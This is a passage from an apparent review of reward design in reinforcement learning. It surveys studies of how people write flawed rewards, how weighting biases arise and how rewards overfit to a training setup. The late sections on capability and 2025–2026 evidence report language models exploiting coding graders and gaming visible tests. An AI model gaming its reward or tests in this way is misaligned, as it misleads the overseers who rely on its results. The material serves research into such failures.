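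"Experts" is also a generous description. The participants were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher, and they could qualify by passing a thorough course on reinforcement learning. More experienced engineers might do better, but the published results aren't broken down by experience. However, researchers who had published in leading venues designed the flawed driving rewards, so experience probably doesn't eliminate the problem.

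The strongest reason not to quote 53% as a general failure rate is that the experiment used only one task, a limitation that Booth and colleagues acknowledge. Hungry-Thirsty is tiny, which should make it easier than real work, but it also contains a trap, a useful intermediate state where the agent can stay indefinitely. The failure rate could be far lower on tasks without such a state, and higher on tasks that have many of them or where nobody can run value iteration to check.

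### Later studies

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants. Muslimani and colleagues also used Hungry-Thirsty, but their 11 practitioners chose between finished rewards instead of writing their own. The 11 practitioners in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tuned a reward by hand, but the task was Lunar Lander and the goal was to match a domain expert's preferences.

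In the closest later work, *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course, to write rewards from scratch. Each participant watched a video of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks or a self-driving car fetching a passenger, and then had to write a reward that would produce the same behaviour. They filled in a grid with a score for each pair of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. The reward for an action was the sum of its scores over all the facts true at that moment.

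As in the earlier study, value iteration determined whether a reward was correct, meaning that it could lead to the behaviour in the video. In the main study, 15 people each wrote a reward for each of the three tasks, and 24 of the 45 rewards (53%) were wrong.

The match with the earlier 53% is a coincidence. Booth and colleagues counted people with some training in the field who had an hour and could watch their agents learn, whereas Rani and colleagues counted answers from mostly untrained people who spent about two and a half minutes on each and couldn't test them. Given those differences, the participants in Rani and colleagues' study did rather well.

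They did better still in two follow-ups, getting 5 of 15 rewards wrong in each. One used new videos that highlighted facts becoming false. The other used only the suitcase task and asked for scores for facts but not actions. Rani and colleagues infer from the second follow-up that leaving out the actions makes rewards harder to write. The evidence is weak, because the error rate was lower than in the main study and the follow-up covered only one of the three tasks.

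Participants also described the same behaviour as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end. They found this easier than writing rewards, but 37 of the 45 goals in the main study were wrong. Participants tended to include facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase that it later puts down. With the clearer videos, 4 of 15 goals were wrong, about the same as for rewards. At least some of the difficulty in writing rewards may therefore come from having to specify behaviour exactly, whatever the format.

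A separate group of 15 participants saw finished rewards and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Recognizing what a simple reward leads to seems much easier than writing one, though the comparison makes recognition look easier than it is, because these participants only had to rule out two alternatives.

The standard for correct rewards was lenient in that a reward passed even if other behaviour was equally good under it, which was true of 4 of the 21 correct answers. A grid full of zeros would therefore pass, because it makes every behaviour optimal. The tasks were also easier. Nothing in them happened at random, and Rani and colleagues note that the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so a reward like P23's, which fails because it makes staying at the water worthwhile, could not fail that way.

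## What makes it hard for people to turn a goal into numbers?

The participants in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment talked aloud while they worked, which left a record of how they chose their numbers. Booth and colleagues summarized each of the 990 statements in the transcripts, then grouped the summaries into 212 narrow themes and then 10 broad ones.

Of the 30 participants, 25 (83%) chose numbers to reflect how good each state was to be in. P28, for example, gave −1 to the worst state and 1 to the best, decided that hunger alone was not so bad and gave it −0.25, and gave the last state "some arbitrary small value". Only nine participants (30%) mentioned rewards adding up or how often the agent would visit a state. Learning algorithms work with the sum of the rewards, so they would use most participants' numbers differently from how the participants meant them.

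### A sensible ranking with a bad result

P25 reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both was worst. The numbers follow that ranking:

| State | P25's reward |
|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| neither | 1 |

Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. A simplified calculation shows why. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, so suppose that it always gets 10 steps free of thirst. If it stays at the water, it spends 10 steps hungry but not thirsty and then one step thirsty before it drinks again, for an average per step of

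(10 × 0.3 − 1) / 11 ≈ 0.18

If it commutes to food d steps away, it eats for 10 steps, walks d steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, and walks d steps back while only hungry. Ignoring the chance of getting thirsty on the way back, the average is

(10 × 1 − d × 1 + d × 0.3) / (10 + 2d)

This comes to about 0.49 when the food is 3 steps away and 0.13 when it is 9 steps away. Like P23's reward, this one therefore favours walking to nearby food and ignoring distant food. If we allow for trips cut short by thirst, the figures fall to about 0.32 and −0.08, but the resulting behaviour is the same.

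P25's ranking is reasonable as a ranking of the agent's prospects. At the food, an agent that is hungry but not thirsty can eat on the next step, while one that has just eaten but is thirsty must walk to the water and back before its next meal. But the learning algorithm already computes these prospects as the value V(s). If the designer also rewards good prospects directly, the agent can collect that reward at every step without ever eating.

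Other numbers with the same ranking would have worked. If the rewards in the table were −0.02, 0, −0.01 and 1, from top to bottom, the agent would earn nothing or slightly less for standing at the water, and trips to the food would have a positive average reward even over 9 steps. Ranking the four states doesn't determine how far apart their rewards should be, because that depends on how long the agent spends in each state.

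P23 did think about accumulation, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the agent would collect it at the water. Yet P23's invalid reward gives 0.5 for exactly that state. Booth and colleagues don't say when in the session P23 made the remark. Removing the positive numbers would not by itself fix the reward. Every run in this game lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 1 from all four numbers would make them all zero or negative without changing which policy is best.

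Potential-based shaping offers a safe way to use a designer's sense of how good each state is. If the designer's grades for the states serve as the potential Φ, the agent earns nothing extra by waiting in a fairly good state. Participants in the experiment couldn't use this method because they could only attach a fixed number to each state.

Booth and colleagues conclude from reading transcripts that people wrote invalid rewards mainly because they didn't consider how rewards accumulate. But grading states didn't always lead to failure. Fourteen people submitted rewards that were valid in the hardest layout, and only five people didn't grade states, so at least nine of the fourteen did. Participants also used other approaches, often several in one session. P25 adjusted a scaling setting after hearing that it was important, and about half of the participants changed a reward after spotting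 a specific error in it.

### Trainers who press a reward key

People without training in reinforcement learning also tend to reward the present step and overlook the sum of rewards over time. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied trainers who watch an agent and press one key to reward it and another to punish it. The software counts the presses as 1 and −1, learns to predict what the trainer would give for each action in each state, and uses the predictions as the reward function, which the trainer never sees.

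Most trainers reward more than they punish. Knox and Stone looked at records of 27 people teaching an agent to play Tetris and 19 teaching a simulated car to get up a hill. Of the 46, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear 10 lines per game, but their trainers still gave mostly reward.

When reaching the goal ends the run, rewards meant to encourage the agent along the way can create a loop like the one that kept the boat circling past checkpoints. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earns an average of only 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, so the path to the goal has to be worth more than 50 for the agent to prefer it.

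Knox and Stone first tested this by training new agents on each of the 19 reward functions that trainers had produced for the hill-climbing car, using a range of discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. However, the original trainers had been teaching an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they may have adapted their feedback to it.

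A second experiment removed that doubt by having people train the agent live. Each of 42 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each robot one of five discount factors, from 0 (only the immediate reward counts) to 1 (no discounting). The more weight the robot gave to later rewards, the less often it learned the task. The groups had only 7 to 10 people each, but the difference between the two extremes was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's feedback gave a positive total reward for at least one loop through the maze.

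The trainers adjusted somewhat. When the discount factor was 0.99 or 1, most of them gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer with a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still left a loop that earned the agent net positive reward.

Changing the task helped more. Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with a robot that returned to the start when it reached the goal and kept collecting reward. Reaching the goal no longer ended the reward, and robots with a discount factor of 0.99 learned about as well as those with low discount factors. The 0.99 robots also seemed to learn more about the goal. Of the 19 that learned the route, 18 could reach the goal from every off-route square that Knox and Stone tried, and 9 found another way when an obstacle blocked the route. No robot with a discount factor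 below 0.9 found a way around the obstacle.

This remedy required a robot that could calculate a nearly optimal policy for the whole maze. Performance fell sharply when Knox and Stone used an algorithm that, like many algorithms for larger problems, mainly updated its estimates for nearby squares. For current applications, they recommended agents that consider only immediate reward, which suits trainers who judge one action at a time.

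That advice wouldn't fix P25's reward. A short-sighted agent can follow rewards that rate its actions, but P25 rated states. An agent at the water that is hungry but not thirsty gets 0.3 for drinking and usually the same 0.3 for setting out towards the food, so it has no reason to leave.

### Rewards as messages

Besides short-sightedness, part of the explanation may be that people use rewards to tell a learner what is correct, as Ho, Cushman and colleagues propose in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). Parents who give a child a sweet for using the toilet want the child to conclude that using the toilet is right, not that the toilet is a good source of sweets.

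A learner that reads rewards as messages can be described with Bayes' rule:

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback₁ | policy) × P(feedback₂ | policy) × ...

P(policy) is the learner's estimate, before any feedback, of how likely the teacher is to want a given policy. Each later term is the chance that a teacher who wanted that policy would have given that piece of feedback. The hundredth biscuit for the same step only confirms what this learner already believes, whereas a learner that maximizes reward gains as much from it as from the first.

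In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online helped train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Participants saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The feedback of 36 participants contained a loop of moves that a dog could repeat for a net gain in reward. Ho and colleagues identified these loops partly from participants' answers about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback. When they instead treated the responses as numbers, with a discount factor of 0.99, 38 of the 39 sets of feedback produced a loop.

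Most participants taught in one of two ways. Fifteen people rewarded moves in the right direction and punished other moves. Another 16 judged the square the dog stepped onto, so a dog on the path earned a reward even when it was walking away from the house. P25 did much the same, grading where the agent was rather than what it was achieving.

The participants had seen only isolated moves, and they might have fixed the loops if they had watched a dog progress. In a later experiment, 41 people taught a single dog that was scripted to improve at first and then perform perfectly for seven simulated days. They gradually reduced the rewards for the intermediate steps but didn't stop giving them. By the end, the average total reward for one long loop through the garden was no longer clearly above zero.

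The most informative experiments used virtual dogs that learned from people's feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three studies with 180 people each, and assigned each person a dog with one of six learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms treated feedback as messages, and four maximized it. A simulated teacher could teach all six by rewarding only reaching the house and punishing stepping into the garden or going backwards. The human teachers got all six to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as messages reliably entered the house. The others tended to stay outside and keep collecting rewards, and their teachers didn't respond by reducing the rewards for intermediate steps. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child.

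These results are strong evidence that people don't naturally design rewards as incentives, but weaker evidence that people mean rewards as messages. A teacher who never looked past the current step would produce the same loops, and the 16 people who judged squares didn't fit Ho and colleagues' version of the message account. The participants also had little reason to expect a learner that would exploit their rewards. Reward designers know that their algorithm maximizes a sum of rewards, but most of Booth and colleagues' participants still graded states, so that knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this.

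Knox asks in a lecture whether the word "reward" is part of the problem. In everyday speech, a reward is a response to something somebody has just done. Other fields have names for the total, such as utility, fitness or score, and often have no name for the amount added at each step. Knox suggests choosing rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time it took. If it gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of winning. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal sounds just as natural, but its return only counts those steps, so the agent can gain by moving back and forth, as with the bicycle's bonus. Knox reports no experiment on whether this advice helps designers.

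### Asking how important something is

A designer who thinks in totals still has to decide how much of one total to give up for more of another. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ on several attributes, have studied this problem since at least the 1970s. They often score an option as a weighted sum of its scores on each attribute, much like a linear reward for a whole trajectory. On each attribute, the worst option under consideration gets 0 and the best gets 1.

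Suppose a restaurant robot clears glasses from tables. In the runs its designer is comparing, the robot takes 10 to 20 minutes and breaks 0 to 5 glasses. The designer says breakage is twice as important as time, which gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. One glass is a fifth of the range for breakage, so breaking one lowers the reward by 2/3 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.133. One minute is a tenth of the range for time, so each extra minute lowers the reward by 1/3 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.033. Breaking a glass therefore lowers the reward as much as taking 4 extra minutes.

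With some slower runs added, the times might range from 10 to 60 minutes. If the designer still says that breakage is twice as important, each minute lowers the reward by only 1/3 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.0067, and one broken glass counts as much as 20 minutes. To keep a broken glass equal to 4 minutes, the designer would have to raise the weight on time from 0.33 to 0.71.

When the ranges of attributes change, people adjust their weights much less than multiattribute utility theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) varied the ranges and measured the adjustment on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full adjustment the theory requires. The average was 0.34. The bias was smaller when the weights came from a regression procedure than when people stated the ratios directly.

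Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, ran two experiments and suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance. If so, it makes sense for them to ignore an artificial change to the list of options. The designer who says that breakage is twice as important might be thinking of ordinary runs, regardless of which runs are on the list. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges.

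The weights people choose depend on the number of attributes as well as their range. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, split three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes and asked people to weight the objectives. People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were split in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from judgements of whole options.

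People tend to give an objective more total weight when it is split into more parts. Jacobi and Hobbs's *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) explains this by supposing that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. If a driving reward has one term each for safety, speed and comfort, equal weights give safety a third of the total. If the designer replaces the safety term with four terms, such as collisions, near misses, hard braking and lane departures, equal weights give safety two thirds. A designer who starts there and adjusts too little will end up with a more cautious car, though nobody decided that safety should count for more.

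### Swing weighting

Decision analysts partly correct for range neglect with swing weighting, in which people compare specific improvements instead of judging importance in general. For the restaurant robot, the designer would imagine the worst run, which takes 60 minutes and breaks 5 glasses, and choose between cutting the time to 10 minutes and breaking no glasses. A designer who values a glass at 4 minutes would choose the shorter time, because it saves 50 minutes and the 5 glasses are worth only 20 minutes.

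The designer gives the preferred improvement 100 points and rates the other in proportion, here at 40. Dividing each score by its range gives weights that can be used directly in a reward function: 100 / 50 = 2 points lost per minute and 40 / 5 = 8 points lost per glass. Dividing the 100 points for time by the total of 140 gives the earlier figure of 0.71.

Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared swing weighting with two other methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range of an attribute's values. Swing weights did, as did weights from trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute a person would give up for another. Both changed less than the theory requires.

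These experiments on ranges, splitting and swing weights didn't involve reward functions, so applying them to reward design is an analogy. The analogy is closest when designers rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. Many reward functions use raw units instead, such as points per metre, and then the weight shouldn't change when the range does. Range neglect wouldn't harm a designer who had a definite trade-off in mind, such as 4 minutes per glass. It would harm one who thought only that breakage was "twice as important" and set the weights to 2 and 1, because the trade-off would then depend on whether the robot measured time in minutes or seconds. Designers might also correct some of these mistakes through trial and error, which people filling in a questionnaire about importance can't do.

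*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) adapts to reward design the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's advice to work out what people value before looking at the available options. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For instance, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be ways of saving time. The designer then drops measurements that others already account for and fits the weights to people's preferences. Removing this overlap should reduce the splitting bias, but the designer has to know which measurements cause which.

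Swing questions might also help with accumulation, because they are about totals over a whole run. Under P25's reward, 200 steps spent hungry but not thirsty are worth up to 60 (200 × 0.3). In the hardest layout, the best policy for the real task eats about 45 meals, which are worth at most 45. A designer who saw those totals side by side would probably lower the 0.3.

But someone has to supply the ranges. P25 would have needed to know that an agent could spend a whole run at the water, and the designer of the boat race would have needed to know that a boat could pass one checkpoint 40 times. If the designer had imagined only boats that passed between 0 and 8 checkpoints, a swing question would have helped them choose a weight carefully, but for the wrong range.

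## Why can a reward that worked during tuning fail later?

Designers remove many bad weights by trial and error, changing them when they see the agent misbehave. But they tune the weights using one algorithm, one group of settings and one length of training. Weights that produce good behaviour under those conditions can fail when any of them changes, or when the agent becomes more capable.

### Rewards that suit one training setup

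In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the data used to build it but predicts new data badly. Booth and colleagues extend the idea to rewards, with training setups in place of data. A setup consists of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M(r, D) be the average true performance of agents that learn from reward r in setups drawn from a collection D. A reward r₁ is overfit to the tuning setups D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

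M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is the wider range of setups. In words, r₁ wins where the designer tuned it and loses overall.

Booth and colleagues tested how much the setup matters in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid game from their experiment with 30 participants. They built 5,196 rewards by choosing each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropping rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the future reward from every action in every state. They ranked the rewards by how many meals the agents ate during training, then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates.

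They also ranked 107 rewards that participants had written, all valid in easy layouts, under four algorithms. These included DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly.

The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each pair of rankings. This is the share of reward pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

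| Rewards | Setups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
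| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means the two rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

One of the 5,196 rewards gave 0.1 for each step on which the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 for every other step. In 1,000 further trials, agents ate about 47 meals per run at a discount factor of 0.8 but about 6 at 0.99. The reward itself seems sound, because it amounts to adding 1.1 for each step without hunger or thirst and subtracting 1 on every step. All runs last equally long, so the subtraction makes no difference here.

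The failure probably comes from the learning process. If the agent's estimates start near zero, every action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it keeps switching until the estimates have fallen to realistic levels. A reward of −1 per step forever is worth −1 / (1 − 0.8) = −5 with a discount factor of 0.8 and −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the estimates have about twenty times as far to fall with the higher factor.

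Changing the algorithm can matter as much. One participant's reward gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for hungry only, 0.5 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. DDQN agents trained on it ate 232,055 meals over 5,000 runs, or about 46 per run, while A2C agents ate 107 meals in total. Booth and colleagues chose this reward because the gap was so large, and luck tends to exaggerate gaps chosen for their size. The gap was smaller but still large in 30 new trials, where DDQN agents averaged about 28 meals per run and A2C agents about 3.

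Some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, since each score averages only ten agents. The published correlations don't include two repeats of the same setup, which would show how much a ranking changes by chance. The scores also count meals eaten during training, so two rewards that produce equally good agents in the end could still rank far apart if agents learn faster from one of them.

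*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) also found evidence that reward weights and hyperparameters depend on each other in several tasks, more strongly in some than in others. Tuning both together worked at least as well as tuning one at a time, and the resulting policies varied less.

### The rewards that participants discarded

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among their 30 participants. Twenty-two had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. The researchers trained new agents on every reward these 22 had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward beat the submitted one by an average of at least 4 meals per run over 5,000 runs with at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for example, discarded a reward that led DDQN agents to eat about 28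 meals per run and submitted one that led them to eat 0.2.

This measure is looser than the formal definition. It ignores the algorithm and settings each participant chose, so it can't show that the submitted rewards did better in the setups where people had tuned them. A submitted reward counted as overfit if it did worse in a single comparison, even if it did better with the other two algorithms. People who tried more rewards therefore had more chances to be counted. Participants also had no incentive to find a reward that worked in other setups, because their bonus depended only on the setup they submitted.

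### Rewards for limited agents

Sometimes designers have a good reason to give an agent a reward that differs from the goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem, by analogy with evolution. Reproductive success is what counts in evolution, but animals find food and play rewarding in themselves. In the same way, a designer can look for

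r* = the reward r with the highest average F(h)

where h is the whole lifetime of a particular agent learning from r, and F(h) scores that lifetime by the designer's goal. The search includes the reward that states the goal directly, so r* can't do worse than that reward, and it may do much better.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, a new one appears at one of the other two ends, but the bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same square. The bird plans with a model that doesn't account for where it has already looked, so the model keeps predicting food where the bird found it before. With a reward of 1 per worm, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It ate 60.5 when moving at random and 408.7 with the best reward their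 search found.

That reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something the bird hadn't recently done in the same place. The novelty term makes up for the bird's lack of memory, so its weight doesn't mean that novelty matters nearly seven times as much as food. Potential-based shaping couldn't have done this, because it preserves the best policy, and the policy that looks best to this bird under the true reward is the one that gets it stuck. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) also proves that such shaping leaves the average update unchanged in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, and can make the updates noisier.

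A similar argument applies to language models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, in a simplified setting, a mediocre answer can stall training for an arbitrarily long time if the model already gives it more often than the best answer. Giving the mediocre answer less reward than it deserves can therefore speed up learning. They also show in experiments that partial credit can do harm when a model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

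### When a deliberate mismatch is justified

The case for using a reward that differs from the designer's goal depends on the agent's limits. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested birds that could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. Rewarding novelty helped most at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach food from anywhere, no reward did better than counting worms. The paper retuned the weights for each depth, so its results don't show what happens if the designer keeps the old weights while the agent improves. A bird that could see and plan perfectly would still be rewarded mostly for novelty if the weights stayed at 0.147 for worms and 0.989 for novelty.

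The right reward can also change during a single training run. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet. At several points they copied the agent, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results. Early comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward, while later ones consistently favoured a reward closer to the task. Starting with the dense reward and then switching gave a final success rate of 16%, compared with 2% when the task reward was used throughout. These averages come from only eight training runs per method, and doubling the time on the dense reward before switching gave 9%.

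A designer who uses a mismatched reward also needs a separate measure of the goal. The bird's designers compared rewards by how many worms the bird ate, regardless of the return each reward gave. In Hungry-Thirsty, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that only a narrow range of extra penalties for thirst, peaking around 0.04, did better than ignoring thirst. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often but led it to eat less. A designer who looked only at the return could easily miss that the agent was eating less.

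Even a careful search for rewards that serve the true goal protects only against problems present during the search. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards that would help agents learn grid tasks with keys and doors. Agents received these rewards for satisfying artificial "needs" to see new views, pick up objects, drop them and open or close doors. The selected reward helped on the tasks used in the search and on a new one. Metoyer then added an action that instantly satisfied every need. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than with no added reward. This is likely because three of the four needs never return once satisfied, so after using the shortcut, the agent received nothing extra for picking up the key or opening the door.

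Metoyer's search also shows how picking the best score can mislead a designer. The three finalists from the main search method all scored lower when Metoyer retrained agents with new random seeds, by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The same problem affects a designer who trains one agent on each of several rewards and keeps the reward that scores best.

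### More capable agents

A reward can also fail because the agent gets better at maximizing it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: motorway traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward, which they had defined themselves. They sorted the flaws into three types.

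| Type of error | What is wrong | Example from traffic | Proxies for which true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | the features are right but their weights are wrong | too small a penalty for lane changes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | different features stand in for the goal | average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | the reward covers too small an area or period | speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

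In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway drove faster. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never got through and the average commute became much longer. Pan and colleagues call this sudden change in behaviour as networks grow a phase transition, and they saw one for four of the nine proxies.

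In the pandemic simulation, the proxy counted harm to health and the economy but left out the political damage from restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low but did more political damage. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy measured health risk, while the true reward measured the patient's expected costs. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall.

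The last two results depend heavily on what counts as the true reward. Many patients would prefer the safer treatment even if it cost more, and by that standard the larger network did better. The traffic result is more convincing, because few people would want a traffic system that raises average speed by leaving some cars stuck.

In the other four cases, the true reward didn't fall as the networks grew. For instance, when the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the game, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start. Training length also mattered. Under another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no worse, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

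Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to a fall, compared with four of the five that used the wrong features or too narrow a scope. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a designer should check for missing features before tuning the reward weights.

Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward is not enough to rule out later failure. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs per agent, both early in training and later. It was positive in most of the cases where the true reward fell, and it was higher early in training, when a designer might be most inclined to trust it.

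In Shang and colleagues' theory, an error in the reward for an output that the model almost never produces has little effect on training, so the error can stay hidden. But their guarantee holds only for a limited training time T, and a longer T requires the output's initial probability to be exponentially smaller. An error that made no difference in a short tuning run could therefore matter in a longer one.

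### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since reused Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and run similar tests on language models. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the simulations to test a method for repairing rewards. They argue that most known examples of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, involve rewards that are too high for some behaviour. Designers misjudge how small rewards add up, or which actions will earn the most.

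Results on how capability affects reward hacking are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one coding environment, reward hacking appeared only in models that were above a certain size and could predict what the grader would accept.

*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend on long coding tasks. Strong and weak models passed nearly all the tests they could see, but weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same specification. The gap between visible and hidden test results shrank as general capability rose, though even the strongest models had one. Weaker models may have failed some hidden tests because they couldn't build working software, rather than because they exploited the visible tests.

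These results are compatible, because a more capable agent is better both at doing the task and at exploiting the reward. On coding tasks, a model that can write a correct program already passes the visible tests and has less to gain from a shortcut. In the traffic simulation, stopping the cars gave a higher average speed than merging properly ever could, so a better optimizer was bound to move away from the goal.

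*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on two small language models that could hack their coding reward. When given easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, while the other, which found fewer correct solutions, went back to hacking. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models returned to hacking sooner.

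It is hard to isolate the effect of size by comparing different models, because they also differ in training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that training can greatly affect how often a model exploits the reward, even when size stays the same.

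### What one trained agent can tell a designer

Watching one trained agent tests the reward and the training together, so the agent may behave badly even if the reward is sound. For example, a designer who saw agents eat only 6 meals per run under the reward of 0.1 and −1 might change the reward, although lowering the discount factor would have been enough.

One way to tell the difference is to script a good run by hand and score it with the same reward. An agent that is hungry or thirsty for all 200 steps gets −200, while one that spends 40 of those steps neither hungry nor thirsty gets −200 + 40 × 1.1 = −156. The better run scores higher, so the training is at fault. But in the boat race, circling earned more than racing, so the reward was at fault.

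Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have found the loophole yet. To look for one, a designer can train for longer, use a larger network or switch algorithms, and check whether the return rises while performance on the real task falls. Designers also need to recheck the reward whenever the agent gains new actions, as Metoyer's shortcut shows.

These checks require a measure of the task that stays fixed while the designer adjusts the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one for training that the designer can tune freely. This also makes research comparisons fairer. If researchers tune a reward for a complete algorithm and then remove one component, performance may drop only because the reward suited the complete version.

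If measuring the true goal is impractical, a designer could check whether a new agent acts very differently from an older, trusted one. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that do this on five traffic and pandemic tasks. For each detector, there was at least one task where it had less than a 60% chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

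## What information does a human-designed reward carry about the designer's goal?

Designers tune a reward until the agent behaves well in the situations they try. The final reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations, but much weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses this difference. A program works out which true rewards could have led the designer to choose the given reward, rather than taking that reward literally.

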